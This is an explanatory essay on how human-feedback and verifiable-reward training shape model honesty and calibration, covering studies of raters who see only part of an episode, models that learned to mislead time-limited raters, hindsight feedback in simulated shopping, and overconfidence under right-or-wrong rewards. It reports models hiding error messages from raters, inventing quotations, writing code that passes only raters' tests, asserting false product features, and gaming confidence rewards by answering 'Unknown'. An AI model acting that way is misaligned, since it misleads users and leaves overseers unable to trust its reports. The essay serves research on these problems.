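| The listing wrongly gives 8K, and the chatbot repeats it | Wrong | False | Wrong |

The shopper might give all three answers the same high rating. If the listing is right, a different reward or a more direct question could get the chatbot to answer correctly. But even an honest chatbot will mislead the shopper when the listing is wrong, until somebody corrects the data.

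### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what human-feedback training does when the system observes everything and the rater does not. Let $h$ be the full course of events, $G(h)$ its true value to the rater, and $o(h)$ the part that the rater observes. The rater gives a probability $B(h' \mid o)$ to each course of events $h'$ that could lie behind the observation. The value that the rater perceives is therefore

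$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B(h' \mid o(h))\, G(h')$$

The *overestimation error* is the amount by which an episode's perceived value, $G_{\text{obs}}$, exceeds its true value, $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the reverse. In the analysis, raters compare pairs of episodes and tend to prefer the one with the higher perceived value. Given enough comparisons, standard training learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant and selects the policy with the highest average perceived value. That policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it produces more overestimation and a higher perceived value than the truly best policy. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

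The main example is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which the rater dislikes, so let a hidden failure subtract 6 instead of 5. Suppose the installation works half the time and that, when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped after the driver or hidden a failure.

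A hidden failure is worth $1 - 6 = -5$, but the rater can't tell from the log whether the result is worth $1$ or $-5$, and values it at $-2$. A logged failure is worth $-4$, and the rater values it at $-4$. Hiding a failure therefore makes the result 1 point worse but raises the rater's valuation by 2 points.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value | Value the rater perceives |
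|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors unless the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a log with no error messages is hiding a failure. In simulations with an artificial rater, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly at the predicted point.

A more suspicious rater can lead training to a worse policy. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so that the best policy is to stop after the driver, and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater estimates its worth at $-4.4$. Training then selects a policy that attempts the installation and logs everything, which is worth $-2.5$, because the rater can see from the log that the assistant hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*,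 which means reducing the rater's underestimation but getting a worse result.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves a result for cases where the rater's observations depend only on what happened, without random noise. If training selects a policy with higher perceived value but lower true value than the optimal policy, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Perceived value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, and this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have more overestimation than the optimal policy (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification) or both.

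The rater in the first example is wrong about the policy. If the policy always hides errors, there was a failure whenever the log omits CUDA, so the rater should give failure a probability of 100%, not 50%. Lang and colleagues show that perceived and true value would agree on average if raters knew the policy and reasoned perfectly, but they call that assumption unrealistic. Real raters could learn from their mistakes, but only if someone sometimes shows them what the log left out.

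### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

A developer who knows what the rater believed can instead reinterpret the ratings without changing what the rater sees. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases and found the truly best policy in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the developer can't tell from the ratings how much the rater would value each version.

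Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the idea for raters who think in terms of a few important features instead of complete sequences of events. They cite an early experiment in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes believed that it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. Suppose a rater is 90% sure that the hand has grasped the ball, cares about nothing else and gives 9 points. A developer who knows this can work out that a grasp is worth 10 points and that this episode, which had no grasp, is worth 0. In general, the perceived value and the true value are

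$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega R_\omega \qquad\qquad G = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega R_\omega$$

where $R_\omega$ is the value of feature $\omega$, $\epsilon_\omega$ the extent to which the rater believes it is present and $\lambda_\omega$ the extent to which it really is. The developer uses the ratings and the beliefs to solve for $R$, then applies $R$ to what actually happened.

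This requires the developer to know the rater's beliefs, and those beliefs have to vary enough to separate the features. If the rater always believes that a grasped ball is also lifted, the developer can infer from the ratings the combined value of grasping and lifting, but not the value of each. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains. They also show that the model can differ from the rater's true beliefs, as long as it is complete and can represent every set of values and ratings that the true beliefs allow. They suggest building one from a large pre-trained network whose internal features might translate into the rater's concepts.

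The proposal is theoretical, and its hardest requirement to meet may be knowing $\lambda$, the features that were really present. Raters were needed because nobody had an automatic measure of success. If the network supplies $\lambda$ and itself represents events incorrectly, the correction will assign the rater's approval to things that did not happen.

### An experiment with time-limited raters

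In the best-known experiment with real raters, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on ordinary, well-meant rewards would make its mistakes harder for people to detect. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. Each task used 250 questions.

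For the reading task, the reward in human-feedback training came from either a model of earlier raters' judgements on the same kind of question or a general model of preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that raters relied on a few simple tests. In the results table, a false positive is a wrong output that the rater accepts.

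| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater errors, before and after training | False positives, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier raters | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while accuracy barely improved. With the first reward, the raters made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues calculated false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase in false positives.

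The raters' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and raters found their invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. One passed all the rater's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58% of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the students' errors.

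Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger rise in false positives.

### How realistic was the setup?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found two serious problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. During training, the answering model received only the beginning of the passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to determine the answer.

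The model's reported accuracy with the general reward was about 52% before training and 50% after, when guessing would score 50%. In a rerun of this training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. It had almost no way to earn reward by being right, so almost the only way to raise its score was to make its arguments more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. They reran only this setting, out of three, and did not repeat the study with human raters. A model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong, and nobody has measured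 how often raters would accept the mistakes of the model that reached 72%.

The programming result is less vulnerable to the critique. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the same three researchers write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that task came from a weak automatic test designed to imitate raters, not from a model trained on their ratings.

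In a reply included in the essay, the original researchers argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model simulates raters who have no time to check a long article. The second point is reasonable, since real raters often judge answers without reading the source. But it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model that had to answer. A developer who wanted a useful reading assistant would try to give that model the passage.

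The experiment therefore shows that raters can come to accept more errors when training rewards persuasion and offers little chance to improve accuracy. It is poor evidence of the effect's size in a well-designed system, and both starting models were small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters. Similar conditions can still arise when a task is beyond a system's ability. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and report that this has happened in commercial products trained on their users' feedback. They distinguish this feedback from the ratings of paid annotators.

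### Ratings after the consequences

Giving raters more time does not help if the evidence arrives only after they have acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after the rater has seen what followed. Waiting for real consequences is slow and may harm people, so they simulate the consequences. A simulated shopper talks to a chatbot and chooses a product. A *world model* (here a language model that predicts outcomes) then determines whether the product meets the shopper's needs, and the rater judges the conversation after seeing the result.

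Liang and colleagues distinguish two values:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the true state of the world, such as the television's resolution, and $U$ is the expected benefit of what the shopper then does. In the first formula, the chatbot can raise the value by changing the shopper's belief $b$ about the television. In the second, the belief $P_W$ comes from a world model that has no access to the conversation. The chatbot can still influence what the shopper buys, but not how the purchase turns out.

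Tests of the method used simulated shops where the chatbot could see a table of product features and the shopper could not. A purchase that failed to meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed this score below zero, while both rose when the ratings were given after the simulated outcome.

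A study with 200 people then compared two versions of Llama 3 (8B), each trained on a different type of rating. Participants asked the chatbot about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and could return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
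| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome of their purchases, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one served them far worse. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with pre-written answers, and an AI judge, not people, supplied the ratings used in training. Each purchase had a clear result that the researchers could reveal at once, but advice on a career or an investment may take years to prove wrong, and even then the cause may be unclear.

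### When the simulated consequences are wrong

Liang and colleagues make the stronger claim that hindsight helps even when the simulated outcomes come from the system's own world model. They argue that inaccuracies in that model don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes.

A simple case shows what happens when the model is badly wrong. Suppose 40% of products meet a shopper's requirement, a suitable purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one −1. A chatbot trained to please always answers that the product is suitable, and the shopper always buys, for an average score of $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$. Hindsight training makes the chatbot report what its world model predicts. If that model is right about a share $q$ of suitable and unsuitable products alike, the average score is

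$$0.4\,q - 0.6\,(1-q) = q - 0.6$$

With $q$ at 90%, the shopper gains 0.3 on average. At 50%, the shopper loses 0.1 on average, which is better than with flattery but worse than buying nothing. Below 40%, the honest report does more harm than the flattery did. The claim therefore holds in a limited sense, because simulated hindsight removes the reward for telling users something different from what the world model predicts but does not correct the world model.

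Showing raters simulated outcomes may even protect an error in the world model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a laptop's battery lasts all day. A sceptical rater might have marked the recommendation down, but the simulation shows a satisfied customer, so the rating goes up. A real purchase would have exposed the mistake. Like the baker who never tries a price of €6, the system doesn't discover its error, because its simulated experience always agrees with its predictions.

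The argument also requires the world model to stay independent of the chatbot's answers. For a single answer, leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt is enough. But if the same network gives the answers and simulates the outcomes, and developers update both during training, learning to give cheerful answers could make the simulated outcomes more cheerful too. Simulating outcomes with a frozen copy would avoid this, though the copy would keep its original errors.

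### What a model represents and what it claims

In the shopping experiments, the chatbot made claims that contradicted the information it had. In one example, the table available to it showed that no product had 8K resolution. The version trained on immediate ratings said that two products had it, while the version trained with hindsight said that none did. Both versions started from the same model and had the same table, so missing information can't explain the false answer.

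A second 2025 study, *Machine Bullshit* by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, examined this gap more directly. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to the truth. The study estimated a model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question, and compared this with what the model told the user. The index is 1 minus the size of the correlation between belief and claim. A model that always states its belief scores near 0, and so does one that always states the opposite, because both models' claims depend closely on their beliefs. A model that praises every product, whatever its beliefs, scores near 1. The index rose after human-feedback training, which suggests that the model's claims depended less on what it represented as true.

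The index does not establish that the beliefs stayed accurate, and training may have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions. *RLHS* provides some further evidence from a set of tests for false statements unrelated to shopping. The average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Training on immediate ratings made the chatbot much worse for shoppers but barely changed its score on these tests, which is more consistent with a change in what it claims than with a general loss of knowledge.

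Wen and colleagues looked for a similar gap inside their own models. They used a probe that had detected almost all the flawed programs from a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with ordinary rewards. The probe may have measured the wrong signal, or the models may have had no internal sign that their outputs were wrong. The second explanation is plausible for the reading task, because during training the model usually did not see the text it needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

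## Do rewards for checkable answers correct a model's errors or hide them?

Verifiable-reward training uses a program to compare the model's final answer with a known solution. An invented quotation that might persuade a hurried rater has no effect on this comparison, so the training removes the incentive to be convincing, and it usually raises the share of right answers. But because the program checks only the answer, the model's stated confidence and written reasoning can both be wrong without reducing the reward.

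### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and states a confidence $c$ with each answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p$$

The reward does not depend on the confidence $c$. An answer given with 100% confidence gets the same reward as the same answer given with 10% confidence, so training on this reward does not constrain the stated confidence, just as optimising for comfort did not constrain the heating controller's two estimates.

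The reward also favours guessing. "I don't know" scores 0, while a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under right-or-wrong marking, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this marking. Developers compare models on such benchmarks, so the incentive to guess affects which models they release as well as how they train them.

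*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) measures the conflict between raising accuracy and reducing errors on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers had each model answer twice and reply "I don't know" if its answers disagreed. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% but also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When the researchers told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that a wrong answer would lose them 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. These models went through many kinds of training, so the result can't show which kind made them overconfident.

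"Confidence" can also mean the probability the model gives its answer, which the reward does affect. As with ratings from people who always recognise the right answer, training raises the probability of the more likely answer without making that answer right more often. A KL penalty would limit the change, but developers often leave it out of this kind of training.

### Measurements during training

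Most of the experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and makes the answers that scored above average more likely.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, GRPO training on mathematics raised the average confidence of the model Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 49% to 60%. The expected calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, which seems to contradict the paper's claim that calibration got worse. That claim is based on a second measure, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362 and counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. By definition, this measure can't exceed the expected calibration error, but in the published results it often does, so the rise in average confidence is better evidence.

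Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models. They trained each model on 500 examples of a task, either answering commonsense questions or deciding whether a prompt was safe, then tested it on the same dataset and on a similar new one. They took the probability of the final letter or word as the model's confidence. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

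| Test | Accuracy at start | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Accuracy, GRPO | Calibration error at start | Calibration error, fine-tuning | Calibration error, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, same dataset | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Commonsense, new dataset | 91.6% | 91.8% | 94.4% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Safety, same dataset | 81.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
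| Safety, new dataset | 83.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

On average across the three models, reinforcement learning gave about 3 points higher accuracy than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning gave much better calibration, including on new datasets. The fine-tuning trained the models to give a high probability to the correct answer itself, rather than to imitate a demonstrator's reasoning. Training on the answer in this way is fitting in the full sense, so it favours calibration.

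Calibration error was lower after GRPO than before in all twelve combinations of model and test. But for the model in the table, the error after GRPO was almost the same as the share of wrong answers, for example 0.14 against 14% on the last test. That happens when a model is nearly 100% confident in every answer. Training had corrected some of the wrong answers without making the model's confidence more useful for finding the rest. The two methods also differed in that only the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

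Calibration error can fall even while a model's confidence becomes less useful for telling right responses from wrong ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, measured how often a model was more confident in a right response than in a wrong response to the same question. This share fell steadily during GRPO training of the Qwen2.5-Math models, while accuracy rose. As training went on, sampling several responses and keeping the most confident one would have helped a user less.

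### Three proposed explanations

Yaldiz and colleagues trace the problem to the reasoning that comes before the answer. The reasoning has usually reached an answer before the model writes the final letter, so the letter's probability shows how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. This kind of reinforcement learning can only make more common what a model already does some of the time. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from the models before this training and concluded that there were no calibrated responses for it to favour.

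Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They take the average log-probability of a response's tokens as its score. Let $t$ be the score of a right response minus that of a wrong one, so that the model ranks the pair correctly when $t$ is positive. They show that GRPO, in a simplified form, increases the sum of $t$ over all pairs. Suppose two pairs start with gaps of 1 and −1, and training changes them to 5 and −2. The sum rises from 0 to 3, although the model still ranks the second pair wrongly and by a wider margin. Their remedy replaces the sum with a loss of

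$$\log\left(1 + e^{-t}\right)$$

for each pair. Widening a gap that is already large then gains almost nothing, and the same change raises the total loss from 1.63 to 2.13. With this loss, calibration improved by up to 15% for the smaller of two models, and accuracy was as good as with GRPO or better.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* offers a third explanation, that changes to a model that improve its accuracy conflict with those that improve its calibration. Suppose half of a model's responses are confident, with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, and half are hesitant, with 50% confidence and 40% accuracy. Its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 50%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Giving only hesitant responses would shrink the gap to 10 points but lower accuracy to 40%.

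The conflict arises because the example lets the model change only its mix of responses. If it could relabel its confident responses as 60% sure and its hesitant ones as 40% sure, it would be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. The published proof also holds accuracy fixed when deriving how to reduce the calibration gap, although higher accuracy reduces the gap for an overconfident model. The argument is a good reason to train the answer and the stated confidence separately, as the paper later does, but it does not show that accuracy and calibration must conflict.

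### Why do some starting models look calibrated?

Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's result that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tested starting models on two sets of American competition problems, and every one had a calibration error above 0.3. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things.

GPT-4 chose among the letters A to D, and its probabilities for those letters came directly from pre-training, which rewards calibration. Competition mathematics requires a long solution, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that even a base model loses its calibration when it can't predict its answer before working it out.

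Measured calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.075 on MATH-500, where it solved 85% of the problems, but 0.461 on the harder AIME 2024, where it solved 28%. A model that is always highly confident will look well calibrated on an easy test and badly calibrated on a hard one.

The word "base" is also confusing, because some of these papers use it for whatever model training started from. The Qwen3-8B model used here had already been instruction-tuned.

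Finally, a model may have sensible probabilities but be unable to state them. Qwen3-8B's average error on the five mathematics sets was 0.311 when the researchers computed its confidence from token probabilities, and 0.435 when they asked it for a number. A comparison of two models therefore means little unless both use the same questions, answer format and measure of confidence.

### Rewards that include confidence

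A developer can make the stated confidence count. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract its squared error from the usual reward. A right answer then earns $1 - (1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $c$ equals $p$ and reduces the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability maximises the average reward. If $p$ is 0.6, claiming 1.0 gives an average reward of $0.36 - 0.16 = 0.2$, while claiming 0.6 gives 0.36. When the model states the true probability, its average reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the reward still favours answers that are more likely to be right.

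The balance between the two terms is delicate. If the squared error counts $k$ times as much, an honest model earns

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

With $k = 2$, this is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. On a hard question with $p = 0.3$, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns exactly 0. If the squared-error penalty is the only reward, the model can get the maximum on every question by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

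Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that this happens in practice. They trained small models with many different rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on questions about supplied documents, some of which the researchers had removed, and on difficult mathematics problems.

| Reward | Documents, easy | Documents, hard | Mathematics, hard |
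|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| With squared error, $k = 1$ | 63.2% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| With squared error, $k = 2$ | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With $k = 2$, the model lost a larger share of its right answers on hard questions than on easy ones, as the formula predicts. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On another mathematics dataset, $k = 2$ did almost no damage, so a reward that allows this behaviour does not always lead to it.

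Tan and colleagues also connect the squared error to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues, who suggest telling a model that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, for example, the penalty is 3. Suppose a model states one confidence $c$ and takes a version of the quiz for every $t$ from 0 to 1, answering only when $c$ exceeds $t$. If each version is weighted by $2(1-t)$, the total score is $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. A reward for honest confidence therefore prepares a model for users who tolerate different levels of risk. Other weights give other rewards for honest confidence, some of which punish overconfidence more severely. In the experiments, the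 right-or-wrong reward generally produced the most overconfident models.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, including ones on mathematics, science and trivia.

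| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward lowered the calibration error on the task used for training but raised it on new tasks, where accuracy hardly changed. That model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model never had to state its confidence during training, so this comparison somewhat favours the new reward. On the new tasks, the model trained with the squared error was still off by 0.21 on average, a large error for anyone deciding when to trust it. Missing paragraphs are also an unusually clear sign that an answer may be wrong, and a model can learn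 to spot them more easily than a subtle mistake in a proof.

Some of the information needed for calibration was still available after ordinary training. Damani and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the original task and 0.24 on new tasks, where the single model trained with the squared error did slightly better. The second network started from the same base model, so it may have recognised difficult questions without drawing on anything in the first.

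Researchers still disagree about whether the calibration reward lowers accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that Qwen3-8B trained with this reward had 32.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for a GRPO model that also had to state its confidence. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to about two of them, and over all five test sets the difference was less than one point. The paper's own method, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the squared-error reward with $k = 1$ usually lowered accuracy by a point or two at most, but one of their other honest rewards lowered it by about 20 points on the easy problems in one mathematics set. The proofs show which behaviour earns the most reward, but they don't guarantee that training will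 find it.

Rewarding confidence without checking answers can make a model's calibration better or worse. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer whichever of their own responses they were most confident in, without using correct answers. On one science test, this reduced Gemma 2's calibration error from 0.16 to 0.05 with one training algorithm and raised it to 0.19 with another. Because the reward doesn't compare confidence with the truth, any improvement depends on how accurate the model's confidence was to begin with.

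### Forecasting real events

Calibration matters most when nobody can know the answer yet. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 forecasting questions, some from the prediction market Polymarket and most of them synthetic. The model assigned a probability to each event, and its reward depended on the squared error once the outcome was known. Averaging seven of its forecasts per question gave a squared error of 0.193, compared with 0.25 for always guessing 50%. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, had about the same squared error but a higher calibration error than the trained model's 0.042.

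This result shows that reinforcement learning does not always make models overconfident. With a suitable reward, tuning for the outcome is almost the same as fitting the process, because the reward is highest when the model states the probability that best predicts what happens.

A reward for honest predictions can still fail if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec used synthetic data and results from biological experiments to show that GRPO made models overconfident about uncertain outcomes, while two related algorithms did not. The overconfidence arose because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

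Suppose it rains on 60% of days like today, and a group of forecasts lies close to 0.6. On a rainy day, forecasts slightly above the average earn more, and training pushes the model upwards in proportion to 0.4, the distance to 1. On a dry day, it pushes the model downwards in proportion to 0.6. Rainy days are more common, so the pushes balance on average ($0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.4 \times 0.6$) and the forecast stays near 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both pushes the same size. The upward push is still more frequent, so the forecast drifts towards 1. Removing the division restored calibration in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. Turtel and colleagues also removed it from their version of GRPO, and Tan and colleagues trained without it.

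A developer who finds a model has become overconfident should therefore check the algorithm as well as the reward. Forecasting is also harder to train on in practice than mathematics, because real outcomes arrive slowly and a developer who uses past events has to make sure the model has not already read about them.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3. A program that checks only final answers would reward the first solution, and the error in the method would stay hidden until the pupil got a question like the second.

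*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using school-level word problems. Both kinds led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and feedback on answers needed much less human work. But getting correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. The best results reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on final answers agreed more with human judgements of the steps than with the labels it had learned from. This may be because a network can recognise sound reasoning more easily than it can work out the answer independently.

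Rewards for answers can also improve reasoning without ever checking it. Suppose a share $q$ of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound ones with probability $\beta$. The average reward is $q\alpha + (1-q)\beta$, so compared with this average

$$\text{sound attempts earn } (1-q)(\alpha-\beta) \qquad\qquad \text{unsound attempts earn } -q(\alpha-\beta)$$

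Suppose half the attempts are sound, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time ($\alpha$) and unsound ones 30% of the time ($\beta$). Sound attempts then earn 0.3 more reward than the overall average, and unsound ones 0.3 less. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though a quarter of the right answers before training came from unsound attempts.

The same formula shows when training does harm. If a shortcut works on every question in the training set, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be equal, and the reward does not remove the shortcut. If the sound method is long and the model often makes mistakes in it, $\alpha$ may be 70% and $\beta$ 80%, so training favours the shortcut. Questions with few possible answers are the riskiest, because an unsound attempt at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time.

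Xumeng Wen and colleagues make a version of this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), a response to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) by Yang Yue and colleagues. Yue's group had found that base models solve more problems than their trained versions when both get enough attempts at each problem, and concluded that training mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

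That comparison counted any attempt with the right final answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being right at least once. Xumeng Wen's group counted an attempt only if a second language model also judged the reasoning correct. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts each had. This is the most direct evidence that rewards for answers can also improve reasoning. However, the judge may have missed errors, and the clearest results come from one pair of models and one kind of mathematics.

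Tests with human graders were less favourable to the reasoning models of early 2025. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues had experts mark full written proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model less than 5%, although several of them did well in competitions that require only a numerical answer. Part of the gap reflects the difficulty of the problems, but the graders also found unjustified steps in solutions that the models presented as complete. In July 2025, however, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where judges mark the whole proof. Its training had included material on proofs and multi-step reasoning, so rewards for final answers alone can't explain its success.

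Some developers now try to keep lucky answers out of the training signal. Wang and colleagues exclude responses with correct answers if the original model gives their text a very low probability, because they assume many of these are lucky guesses. The filter made training more stable, but they did not check how many of the excluded responses contained faulty reasoning. Some may have been correct but unusual solutions.

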